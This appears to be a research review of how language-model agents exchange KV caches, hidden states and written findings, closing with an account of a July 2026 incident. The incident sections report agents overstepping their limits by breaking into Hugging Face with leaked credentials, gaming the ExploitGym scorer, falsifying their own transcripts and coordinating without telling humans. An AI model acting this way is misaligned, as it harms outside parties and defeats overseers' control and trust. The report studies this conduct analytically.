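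These tests were small. The MATH-500 results for Qwen3-8B come from a single run on 40 questions, so 10 points is a net difference of four answers. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) ran a larger audit in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, with 500 questions and five runs for each standard benchmark. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, accuracy was 93.68% with either the right or the wrong message, so the reversal that Zhang and Emu found at this model size may have been noise. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy was 1.52 points higher with the right message than with the wrong one, which is the same direction as Zhang and Emu's result but much smaller. Cheng and colleagues didn't test MATH-500, so the larger effects there have yet to be checked on a bigger sample.

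In all seven of their tests with Qwen3 models on standard benchmarks, Cheng and colleagues showed that accuracy with the right message and accuracy with the wrong one differed by no more than 2.8 points. They chose this margin because LatentMAS reports a gain of that size over text. The margin is generous if the real gain is about 1.5 points, but in four of the seven tests the interval for the difference ended below 1 point.

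Cheng and colleagues also gave the sender facts that the receiver couldn't know, to check that an audit that found no effect could have detected one. The sender read four statements such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", in which the names and signal words were random letters. The receiver saw only a question about which of four names went with a given word. With the sender's cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from a sender that had read irrelevant statements, it got 23% to 25% right, which is about chance. With a cache made for a different question, about 64% of its answers matched the answer to that question. A receiver can therefore follow a wrong cache, which makes tampering a concern.

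So a cache can carry invented facts exactly, whereas subliminal learning has so far carried only rough versions of new knowledge. But the sender had only just read these facts, so the experiment doesn't show that a cache can pass on everything a sender's weights have learned about a subject.

Cheng and colleagues also used the random statements to test KVComm, a method that sends only selected layers of the cache. With 11 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, the receiver answered 31% to 33% of the questions correctly, compared with 22% to 23% when it got the wrong message. This was roughly a tenth of the benefit of sending the full cache. The result fits the retention experiment, in which a receiver without the question did badly with only half of the groups.

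### Latent messages compared with text

The standard argument for latent messages is that writing discards much of what a model has computed. *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents* (Wenzel, 2026) confirmed that information is lost, but found that latent messages matched text on tasks that involved concepts in different languages and never outperformed it. Adding latent features to a text message didn't help either. Wenzel measured the loss with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state down into many separate features. After one model wrote a message and another read it, 88% of the original features had been replaced by others. A simple classifier could also identify concepts much more accurately from the latent features (99.4%) than from the text channel (80.4%). Wenzel concludes that the lost features mostly or completely encode the surface form of the text,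 such as its wording, and not the meaning needed for the task.

Other studies report that latent messages work better than text. Ramesh and Li, in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, combined one model's activations with another's partway through the layers. On coordination games and reasoning benchmarks, this outperformed text by up to 27% with less than a quarter of the computation. This result is a best case, as are some of the LatentMAS figures.

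Wenzel's result doesn't directly contradict these findings, because it comes from a different kind of task and a different channel, but it shows that a richer message isn't necessarily more useful. The two audits of LatentMAS support the same conclusion for standard benchmarks, where the receiver can usually work out the answer without help.

Results on programming tasks conflict. Zou and colleagues found that, in the chain arrangement, LatentMAS matched or beat teams that communicated in text. *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* reports that text teams did substantially better on code, although they were much slower. In its mathematics and science tests, LatentMAS did as well or better with the transfer between agents removed entirely. The paper also found no significant loss on any task when the final hidden states were left unconverted, although Zou and colleagues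 had credited the conversion matrix with gains of 2.3% to 5.3%.

An exact copy of the sender can rebuild an ordinary cache if it receives the whole document instead of a summary. Latent thoughts have no text to forward, but LatentMAS generates them without random choices, so a copy could reproduce them by running the sender's instructions again. Passing either kind of cache therefore mainly saves exact copies from repeating work.

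This saving comes with much larger messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that the caches they sent between Qwen3 models took up 27 to 30 megabytes per question, compared with 3 to 4 kilobytes for generated text. People also can't read latent thoughts, so Zou and colleagues offer a debug mode that converts them into text so that developers can trace an error to a particular agent.

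## Translating internal state between different models

Variants of one base model can reuse most layers of each other's caches because their weights are still similar. Separately trained models can't, so a developer has to train an adapter that converts the sender's cache into one the receiver can use. Several groups have built such adapters since 2025. In some tests the receiver did better with a converted cache than with a text message, and in others it couldn't use the cache at all.

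### What an adapter has to reconcile

Suppose Mistral-7B has processed a question and Qwen3-4B has to answer it from Mistral-7B's cache. The two models have different tokenizers, so one might store "Washington" as a single token and the other as "Wash" and "ington". The same text then takes up a different number of positions in each cache. Models can also differ in their number of layers and in how many keys and values each layer stores, as GPT-Neo-1.3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B do.

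The rotations that encode a token's position can also differ, even within a family. The mathematics variant of Qwen2.5-1.5B computes them with a constant of 10,000, while the base model uses 1,000,000. Deng and colleagues had to correct for this difference before comparing the two models.

Simple rules can handle the shapes and positions. Converting between the two models' different learned representations is harder, and the adapter has to learn how to do it from examples.

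### Cache-to-Cache

Fu and colleagues introduced Cache-to-Cache in October 2025. The sending and receiving models read the same text, and a program pairs each of the receiver's tokens with the sender's corresponding token. An adapter converts the sender's keys and values, combines them with the receiver's own, and adds the result to the receiver's cache as a correction. Learned gates control which layers receive the correction.

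The two models can come from different families and have different tokenizers. However, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* that pairing tokens this way only makes sense if both models have read the same text. The receiver can learn how another model processed a question, but it can't learn the contents of a document it hasn't seen. When Chen and colleagues withheld the question from the receiver, Cache-to-Cache solved at most 3% of the competition problems in MATH-500.

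### Aligning the whole cache

Chen and colleagues designed their own method, first published in June 2026, to work with or without the question. It converts a cache in four steps:

1. Remove the sender's rotations from the keys.
2. For each layer $l$ of the receiver, counting from 0, use the sender's layer at the same relative depth. If the sender has $L_S$ layers and the receiver $L_R$, this is layer

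$$a(l)=\min\!\left(\text{round}\!\left(\frac{l\,L_S}{L_R}\right),\,L_S-1\right)$$

3. Pass each set of keys and each set of values in that layer through its own small neural network. The network expands each vector to 16 times its length, then reduces it to the length the receiver uses. A learned gate between 0 and 1 scales the result.
4. Apply the receiver's rotations.

If a sender with 24 layers passes its cache to a receiver with 28, the receiver's layer 14 uses the sender's layer 12, and four of the sender's layers each serve two receiver layers. If the receiver has more sets of keys and values per layer than the sender, the program reuses the sender's sets in rotation.

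Neither language model's weights change during training. In the first phase, both models read the same conversations, and the adapter learns to make the converted cache match the receiver's own cache as closely as possible. For models with different tokenizers, the training program compares only positions where a token ends at the same character in both. In the "Washington" example, it would use the position of "ington" and skip "Wash".

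In the second phase, the adapter learns from the receiver's answers to school mathematics, algebra and science questions. The receiver gets the question in half of the examples and only the converted cache in the other half. The receiver itself wrote the worked solutions used as targets, after being given the correct answers, so the adapter doesn't have to make it imitate another model's style.

The first training phase takes 30,000 steps and the second takes 2,000. Chen and colleagues trained a related adapter on 32 conversations per step, or 960,000 in the first phase. They don't report how many hours of computing this took, and their efficiency comparisons with text exclude training.

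### Results against text messages

Chen and colleagues trained adapters for all six ordered pairs of Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B, and one from Mistral-7B to Qwen3-4B. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B as the receiver. The first three benchmarks resemble the questions in the second phase of training, and the last three don't:

| What Qwen3-4B received | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | MMLU-Redux (%) | MedQA (%) | OpenBookQA (%) |
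|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 82.4 | 44.2 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 88.0 |
| Question and text from Qwen3-8B | 89.4 | 63.2 | 91.0 | 79.4 | 66.5 | 87.0 |
| Question and cache from Qwen3-8B | 91.8 | 83.4 | 93.0 | 77.9 | 66.3 | 89.6 |
| Cache from Qwen3-8B only | 91.4 | 81.6 | 93.6 | 77.1 | 64.6 | 90.0 |
| Question and text from Mistral-7B | 72.3 | 46.2 | 78.3 | 66.0 | 54.2 | 75.2 |
| Question and cache from Mistral-7B | 90.4 | 79.6 | 91.3 | 74.5 | 62.0 | 83.8 |
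| Text from Mistral-7B only | 62.2 | 34.6 | 75.4 | 61.5 | 51.8 | 74.6 |
| Cache from Mistral-7B only | 65.0 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 55.7 | 41.0 | 73.0 |

When the receiver had the question, caches beat text on the first three benchmarks in all six Qwen3 pairs. Text did better on MMLU-Redux in all six pairs and on MedQA in five. Caches also required less computation, because the sender processes the question but doesn't generate any text. With Qwen3-8B as the sender and Qwen3-4B as the receiver, Chen and colleagues estimate about 8 trillion operations per question for caches and 34 trillion for text.

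The last row of the table is good evidence that information can pass between model families. Qwen3-4B solved more than half of the MATH-500 problems without reading them, and their answers are hard to guess. But some information was lost in the conversion. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B got 65.0% right from Mistral's cache, compared with 82.4% when it read the question itself, and on the unfamiliar medical questions it did worse from the cache than from Mistral's text.

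The gains over the receiver alone are harder to interpret. Qwen3-4B solved 44.2% of the MATH-500 problems when it read them itself and 81.6% when it had only Qwen3-8B's cache, even though Qwen3-8B had only read the problems. Part of the difference probably comes from the second phase of training, which taught the adapter to make the receiver produce worked solutions. Replacing Qwen3-8B with a larger sender, Qwen3-14B, lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on all six benchmarks, whether or not Qwen3-4B also had the question.

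The same problem affects a test with three agents. Two copies of Qwen3-8B each read one of the two documents needed to answer a HotpotQA question, before anyone had asked the question. Qwen3-4B then received the question, some irrelevant documents and the two converted caches. It gave exactly the right answer 56.0% of the time, compared with 35.9% when it read all the documents as text. The caches therefore supplied evidence from two separate sources. However, the adapter had also trained on about 20,000 examples of this task, while the text version had no such training.

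### Replacing the receiver's state or adding to it

In October 2026, Deng and colleagues tested whether the way a cache enters the receiver matters. The sender reads the full passage, and the receiver, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reads the version with blanked-out answers. Without a message, Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 18% on the blanked passages (the floor) and 66.5% on the full text (the ceiling), so a useful message should bring the receiver close to 66.5%.

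When the researchers replaced the receiver's keys with the nearest of 6,000 keys it had produced for other passages, accuracy fell to 0%, despite the cosine similarity of 0.826. The receiver's own exact keys, inserted by the same procedure, gave the full 66.5%. In six other models, with 70 million to 3 billion weights, the nearest genuine keys also gave under 1% accuracy.

Deng and colleagues explain this by the softmax in attention, which makes the keys compete. Suppose that the token containing the answer gets a score of 20 from a query and another token gets 18. The softmax gives the answer token

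$$\frac{e^{20}}{e^{20}+e^{18}}\approx 88\%$$

of the attention. If the true key points in exactly the same direction as the query, a key of the same length with a cosine similarity of 0.826 gets a score of only $0.826\times20=16.5$. The answer token's share then falls to about 19%, and the layer mostly reads the wrong token. An error that raised or lowered all the scores equally would do no harm.

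This test measures how much error the receiver tolerates in its keys. It can't show how well a trained adapter could do, because the replacement keys came from unrelated passages and contained nothing about the answer. The best of several methods for constructing keys scored 20%, hardly better than the floor.

They next kept the receiver's cache and let the receiver attend to the sender's cache as well. The sender was an exact copy of the receiver, so its keys already suited the receiver's queries. Accuracy rose to 55.5% with no training and to 69.5% after they trained small changes to the receiver's attention weights. With 200 questions, 69.5% and 66.5% are statistically indistinguishable. When the sender, like the receiver, had read the blanked passage, accuracy was 20%, so the improvement came from the answer in the sender's cache.

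Hidden states tolerated more error than keys, remaining usable down to a similarity of 0.90, whereas keys stopped working at about 0.995. Each layer adds its correction to a token's hidden state without making that state compete with other tokens' states, so a small error should remain small. Deng and colleagues overwrote the receiver's hidden states at the blank with the sender's, and accuracy on 120 questions rose from 20% to 56.7% without any training. Reading the full passage gave 74.2% on the same questions.

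The researchers conclude from these results that a cache should be added and a hidden state replaced. The evidence for replacing hidden states is weaker than they suggest. They say replacement matches reading the passage because both score 74.2%, but the replacement score covers only the 89 questions that the receiver could answer from the full passage, on which reading would score 100% by definition. On all 120 questions, replacement provided about two thirds of the benefit of reading. The researchers also told the program where the blank was and chose the layer from several they had tried. Adding hidden states instead of replacing them scored 43.8% on the 89 questions, but that test also mixed the states of three senders, so the lower score may not be due to adding alone.

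### Why one cross-family transfer failed and another worked

Adding a cache from GPT-Neo-1.3B made Qwen2.5-1.5B less accurate. Qwen answered 18% of the questions correctly alone, but only 1% with GPT-Neo's keys and values converted to the right shape. Training changes to Qwen's attention raised this to at most 8%, compared with 8.5% when GPT-Neo had read the blanked passage, so Qwen got nothing useful from the cache. Transfers of hidden states from GPT-Neo failed too.

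Chen and colleagues nevertheless got information from Mistral-7B to Qwen3-4B. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | GPT-Neo-1.3B to Qwen2.5-1.5B (Deng and colleagues) | Mistral-7B to Qwen3-4B (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | One linear map per layer | A small neural network for each set of keys and each set of values |
| Examples used to fit it | 40 passages | 30,000 training steps, from a pool of 500,000 conversations |
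| Training on answers | 200 questions, first token of the answer only | 2,000 steps on 10,335 questions with worked solutions |
| What this training changed | The receiver's attention | The conversion |
| Where the cache enters | Beside the receiver's own cache of the blanked passage | Before the receiver's prompt, with or without the question |
| Task | Find a short answer in a passage | Solve a problem or choose an answer |

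Training seems the most likely explanation. Deng and colleagues fitted the conversion to 40 passages and then froze it, so the later training could only adapt the receiver's attention to a poor conversion. Their result shows that this adaptation isn't enough, but models from one family may still be able to use another family's caches.

How the cache enters the receiver may also have contributed. In Deng and colleagues' test, the receiver's attention was split between the converted cache and its own cache of nearly the same passage. When Chen and colleagues withheld the question from the receiver, the converted cache was its only version of the question, so a converted cache can replace the receiver's own if training has made it accurate enough. For hidden states, the layer could matter. StateBridge, a 2026 method that Deng and colleagues cite, converts hidden states between different models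 with a rotation and no training. It uses states from the last layer, whereas Deng and colleagues inserted theirs in the middle, where all the remaining layers had to process them.

The task is a less convincing explanation, because a mathematics problem must be transferred at least as accurately as a short fact. One wrong number makes the answer wrong. But Chen and colleagues had trained their adapter on similar problems. This seems to have helped, because the adapter did worse than text on unfamiliar benchmarks when the receiver had only the cache. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

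### Whether the answer depends on the message

An adapter trained on answers can improve the receiver without conveying anything from the sender, for instance by making the receiver answer in the expected format. *Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by giving the receiver a message the sender had produced for a different question, as the audits of LatentMAS did.

The first test used the adapter released with Cache-to-Cache for sending from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B. The adapter raised the receiver's accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on MMLU-Redux, 13.4 on OpenBookQA and 15.4 on ARC-Challenge. Replacing each question's cache with one from a different question changed accuracy by less than half a point on each benchmark, so the improvement came from the adapter.

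Wu and colleagues also trained Cache-to-Cache adapters for six other pairs of models. Replacing the right message with a wrong one usually made little difference there too. However, in 29 of 30 tests the receiver did worse with these adapters than with no message, so they may not be good examples of the method, and the result for the released adapter is more informative.

Their own method, Draft-KV, sends the receiver information it doesn't already have. The sender writes a draft answer, and an adapter converts the keys and values of the draft's tokens at four layers, using one matrix for keys and one for values at each layer. The receiver reads the converted keys and values through a separate attention step and adds the result to its hidden state. The adapter is trained first to let the receiver reproduce a text from its converted cache, then to help the receiver answer questions. The last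 stage of training adds a penalty if a wrong message makes the correct answer much less likely than it would be with no message.

The table gives results on MMLU-Redux with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the receiver, which scores 37.5% alone:

| Sender | Sender alone (%) | Receiver with draft as text (%) | Receiver with Draft-KV (%) | Receiver with wrong Draft-KV message (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.2 | 42.6 | 46.1 | 36.6 |
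| Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 72.1 | 78.0 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.4 | 63.0 | 64.7 | 35.9 |

Here accuracy clearly depends on which message arrives, even when the sender comes from another family. A stronger sender also helps more, unlike in Chen and colleagues' tests. When Wu and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B as the sender and sent the cache of the question instead of the draft, accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 83.5% to 49.8%, and swapping the message then changed accuracy by only 0.2 points. So if the receiver already has the question, another model's cache of it may add almost no information.

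The receiver's scores are close to the sender's, so much of what passes is probably the sender's choice of answer. That isn't all that passes, because on ARC-Challenge the receiver correctly answered 24.1% of the questions the sender got wrong and missed only 1.1% of those the sender got right. Across all the tests in which both models had the question, Draft-KV scored 5.9 points higher than the same draft sent as text. But the adapter had trained on multiple-choice questions and the text version hadn't, so the gap isn't a fair measure of what is lost by sending text. Draft-KV also loses most of the time savings of other cache methods, since the sender has to write the draft.

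When each model had only part of the evidence, the right message raised accuracy by an average of 2.5 points over no message, and a wrong one lowered it by 11. A large difference in accuracy between right and wrong messages can therefore come mostly from the wrong message lowering accuracy, so a test also needs to measure accuracy with no message.

The dual-cache study by Liu and colleagues also splits the evidence between two models. Its adapter, XKV, summarises both models' caches and combines the summaries into one short vector for each of the receiver's layers. XKV then uses these vectors to compute a correction to the keys and values at each position in the receiver's cache. Before training, all corrections are zero, so the receiver behaves as usual.

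Liu and colleagues tested all nine ordered pairings of Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, including each model with itself, on five sets of questions. XKV scored 52.4 on average and text messages scored 48.9. It took 168 milliseconds per question, compared with 1,140 for text. However, the study reports neither the receiver's accuracy without a message nor its accuracy with the wrong one, and the results on questions from HotpotQA give some reason for doubt. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, with text first and XKV second:

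| Sender | Qwen3-0.6B receives | Gemma-3-1B receives | Llama-3.2-3B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.6 / 29.5 | 22.4 / 23.8 | 30.4 / 41.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.5 / 29.5 | 21.7 / 23.9 | 30.4 / 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.1 / 29.3 | 28.3 / 24.4 | 36.1 / 42.1 |

Every receiver did best with text when the largest model wrote the message, but with XKV, changing the sender made a difference of at most 0.6 points. We would expect this if most of the improvement came from training the adapter on such questions. A more favourable explanation is that all three senders had read the same paragraphs and might have encoded them equally well. A test with wrong messages would distinguish between the two explanations.

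### How the number of adapters grows

An adapter works in one direction, and Chen and colleagues need a new one for every pair of models. Each of $n$ models may have to send to the $n-1$ others, so a group needs up to

$$n(n-1)$$

adapters. Three models need 6 and ten need 90. Adding an eleventh model to the group requires another 20, ten for sending and ten for receiving.

The total number of weights depends on the size of each adapter, which varies widely. Draft-KV has 1.05 million weights and XKV 4.55 million on average. Wu and colleagues report that Draft-KV is 348 times smaller than Cache-to-Cache, which implies that Cache-to-Cache has about 365 million. Chen and colleagues' equations give about 303 million for their method when Qwen3 models send to Qwen3-4B. Wu and colleagues' comparison implies only about 38 million for the same method, possibly because they used an earlier version.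 At 303 million weights each, 90 adapters would have more than 27 billion weights, several times as many as most of the models they connect.

If all the models shared a common format, each would need two adapters, one to convert its cache into that format and one to convert back. For $n$ models, that makes $2n$ adapters, so ten models would need 20 and an eleventh would add 2. Similarities between separately trained models' representations suggest that such a format may exist. But every message would be converted twice, and attention is sensitive to small errors in the keys.

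Deng and colleagues tried to reduce the number further, to one adapter per receiver. Senders put their caches into a shared pool without converting them, and the receiver's adapter learns to find the useful one. The researchers trained the adapter with copies of the receiver as senders, then tested it on pools of four caches, one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was 55.0% both with copies and with the instruction-following variant of the same base, but only 13.0% with the code variant and 10.0% with the mathematics variant. One adapter can serve several senders, provided they are very closely related to the receiver.

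The failure with the code variant also suggests that adapters, unlike text messages, will need maintenance. If a developer heavily fine-tunes one of ten models, all 18 adapters that connect it to the others may stop working properly and need further training.

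## Agents that share findings in writing: research teams and the July 2026 incident

AI agents with different experiences usually pass on their findings as text, because text needs no adapter and even models not yet trained will be able to read it. Two groups that did so in 2026 left unusually full records. One was a team of nine research agents that Anthropic set up. The other formed without permission during a test at OpenAI, and about 700 of its agents helped break into Hugging Face.

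### What a written finding contains

The Anthropic team was looking for better ways to train a model on unreliable labels. One of its methods rates each training example by several signs that the label is sound, such as whether similar examples have the same label, then trains the model only on the higher-rated half. An agent that writes this up can pass on a claim (the method works), evidence (the method's scores), a procedure (the steps) and code. The claim alone gives a reader nothing to check. Code is the most exact of the four, because a reader can run it and get the same calculation without understanding why it works.

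The writer's skills stay in its weights. An agent may have learned in training to notice when an experiment has gone wrong. Its report can describe the fault it found, but reading the report doesn't make another agent much better at finding the next one. Failures are also lost if the writer leaves them out. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the paper on the Anthropic team, Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out that human researchers usually publish only their successes. The agents' logs record every failed attempt by default. The paper suggests keeping such logs as a searchable record and training later agents on them, which would move some of the experience into those agents' weights.

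When models share text, the writer's competence seems to matter more than how closely it is related to the reader. In the tests that compared caches with text, drafts from Llama-3.2-3B helped Qwen2.5-0.5B far more than drafts from the small Qwen3-0.6B did, while text from Mistral-7B made Qwen3-4B worse at school mathematics. Copies of the same model that wrote to each other also did better than one copy alone, although the extra computing may explain part of that gain. All these messages were about the question the reader was answering, but notes for later tasks are harder to write because the writer has to guess what will be useful.

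### Nine research agents with a shared forum

The Anthropic team worked on *weak-to-strong supervision*. A weak model labels some data, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The aim is to bring the stronger model as close as possible to the accuracy it would have reached with correct labels. Researchers score a method by the share of the gap that it recovers:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{a_{\text{student}}-a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{correct labels}}-a_{\text{weak}}}$$

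Here $a$ stands for accuracy. If the weak model scores 60% and training on correct labels would give 80%, a student that scores 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Anthropic describes the agents as nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment, but could post findings to a forum and upload its code for the others. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on questions about which of two chat replies is better, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of running time that cost about $18,000.

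We can't tell how much of this result came from sharing, because Wen and colleagues don't report results for a team without the forum. The agents could also submit unlimited solutions for scoring. Some exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the best result, so repeated attempts may account for a good part of the score.

During development, Wen and colleagues compared three ways for agents to access each other's findings. In one, agents searched a database by keyword. In another, they had a more flexible search tool but still typed keyword-like queries. Copying every finding into every sandbox worked best. There, agents could browse and come across things they wouldn't have known to look for. The researchers call these results preliminary and give no scores. If they hold up, a team can lose much of the benefit of its notes when its agents have a poor way of finding them.

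The experiment has better evidence about how the copies chose what to work on. The researchers compared a team in which each agent started with a different research direction and a team that started with none. To measure variety, they sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families and computed the entropy

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of agents working on family $i$ at a given moment. Nine agents in nine families would give 3.17 bits. If six of them moved to one family and three to another, the entropy would fall to 0.92. Without assigned directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team with assigned directions kept its variety, improved faster and finished with a higher score.

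The agents' convergence on self-training probably comes at least partly from tendencies that every copy of the model shares. Before the agents started, the researchers had asked Claude to write a large pool of ideas, and that pool was also skewed towards self-training. Reading the same forum might have added to the convergence.

The written methods didn't always work elsewhere. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to mathematics and coding data. The best method worked on both, but the other failed on code because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse there. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved performance by half a point, which could be noise. The write-up described the whole procedure but gave no reliable account of the conditions it needed, and the agents couldn't have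 given one without testing other models and data.

### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to obtain a secret string, called the *flag*. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes that should have kept them apart.

The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading. The agents made mistakes, so many of the counts are estimates.

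Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the intended weakness can't produce the flag. On 8 July, an agent that had decided its own task was impossible noticed that other agents were using the same store of software packages. It could create folders there that the others could see, so it created one whose name was a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

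The agents were mostly looking for a general way to make the automatic scorer accept impossible tasks as solved. On 9 July the agent that had started the board found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that it thought might help, and asked the others about login details. The next day another agent found working credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and posted them. Early on 11 July that agent found a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers. A different agent posted a reproduction of the result, and hundreds of others stopped their own work to join in.

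Within hours, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%, and that afternoon the attack became the subject of most messages. About 700 agents took part in all. A large fraction, including every main coordinator METR identified, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR suspects some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

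### How findings spread

The agent that started the board was running out of budget when a new agent with the same task and much more budget introduced itself. The older agent posted a file of notes for it. The newcomer learned from the notes, among other things, that someone had already inspected a certain piece of source code, so it didn't repeat the work. Published papers tend to leave out this sort of negative result. The newcomer later organised much of the board's research. METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

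Findings spread better when they came with code. Several agents worked out how to falsify their own transcripts. At least three seem to have done so before the method that became popular, but other agents didn't adopt their techniques. The popular method came as a package with instructions, and at least 30 agents had used some technique of this kind by the end of that day. METR thinks the packaging may explain the difference, but it can't be sure its reconstructed times are right. Also, one of the three earlier agents stopped running 22 seconds after it succeeded, so it had no chance to tell anyone.

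Most of the board's messages contained less than that. METR sorted them automatically and counted about 37,000 that shared information or ideas and 19,000 questions and requests, but fewer than 7,000 that reported results. Many were so terse that an outsider could hardly follow them. The founding message contained little more than the statement that a bug had "no consumer", meaning that no other part of the program used its output. Other agents often understood such messages at once. METR suggests this was because they shared context, as instances of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. If so, a common training history makes even text more efficient, because the writer can leave out whatever the reader would fill in correctly. Nobody tested this by showing the messages to an unrelated model.

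### How the goal spread

METR had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several, and the investigators didn't check the labels closely:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
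| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents in the attack appear to have joined because another agent gave them a job. Nearly all already wanted to pass their task, and the board gave them a new way to do it, so they adopted the attack as a subgoal because it seemed useful for passing. Many had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help and hoped to find something there.

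The board also affected what the agents considered acceptable. They often recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, but this rarely stopped them. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and went ahead because "task impossible, peers doing it". Some agents took risks for the group. Some experiments on the scorer were likely to ruin the run of the agent that tried them, and agents recruited others with little budget left to do it. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, then agreed under pressure, partly because it thought its own task was already lost.

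Objections could also spread. An agent with access to someone else's email account asked the board whether to write to a dataset's owner. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first complied. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. In some cases they reported problems to the board instead, as though it had authority over them.

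### Fast communication, identical dispositions or a shared task?

The three explanations make different predictions. If communication was decisive, the same agents without the board would have stayed near their own tasks. If the agents' dispositions were decisive, agents from another model would have behaved differently on the same board. If the task was decisive, agents with solvable tasks would have had little interest in the board.

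The evidence for the task is strong. No model OpenAI has tested has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's own report on the incident. These make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

All the agents also faced the same scorer, so one trick could help them all. This gave agents with different tasks and no prior contact a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't explain why they did so by breaking into another company.

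Some of what looks like rapid spread was separate copies of a model coming up with the same idea independently. About 95% of the attackers were instances of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. During training, agents had occasionally improvised their own channels for exchanging information, and the training process had rewarded this. Agents were already leaving each other messages in the package store in May. OpenAI wiped that store on 6 July, and two days later agents had built new boards in it. The agent that founded the main board didn't know that another board had already existed for five hours. Agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes twice, five hours apart, before anyone copied the idea.

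The remaining 5% or so of the attackers were agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. That model accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that METR obtained by searching for use of the board. These figures imply that roughly 60% of the internal model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with roughly 30% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is a crude estimate from rounded numbers, and the two groups may have had different tasks and budgets. It suggests that the models' dispositions mattered, but that an agent could take part without being a copy of the others.

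Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the board, so having the same weights did not guarantee participation. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use it. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, adding the system prompt and software that surround its public products reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure, by more than a hundredfold in the largest case.

Communication best explains the speed and scale of the incident. One agent found the credentials and the way in, and within hours hundreds of others were building on its work. An agent couldn't do some experiments alone, because it could learn how the scorer treated its answer only after its run had ended, when only other agents could use the information. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises a separate study with a similar result, in which teams of agents found more effective solutions than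 single agents, but ones less aligned with what their developers wanted.

Written findings can also outlast the agents that wrote them. On 19 July, agents from a different internal OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access to it. They didn't need the earlier agents' weights or any contact with those agents.

The most plausible account combines all three explanations. Impossible tasks led many agents to look for a way around the scorer, their training made them likely to look in the same places and to cooperate when they met, and the board spread one agent's discovery to all the others. We can't tell from the incident how much each factor contributed. Finding out would require experiments that change one factor at a time, by removing the board, changing the model or making every task solvable.

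### When copies agree

Agents on the board reached a correct answer and a false one within its first hours, and many agents accepted both. The correct one was a way to work out the flag for any task. One agent proposed it from published information, and another, which had extracted its real flag, confirmed that the method gave the same flag. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, says in a summary of the full report that the agents had this universal cheat within four hours.

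They didn't use it, because they also believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag. The agents got this belief from their reading of the ExploitGym paper. The board's founder repeated it as fact in messages to its successor, and hundreds of agents then spent days trying to fool the supposed check. Their agreement was very weak evidence that the check existed, since they were similar models that had read the same paper or each other's messages about it.

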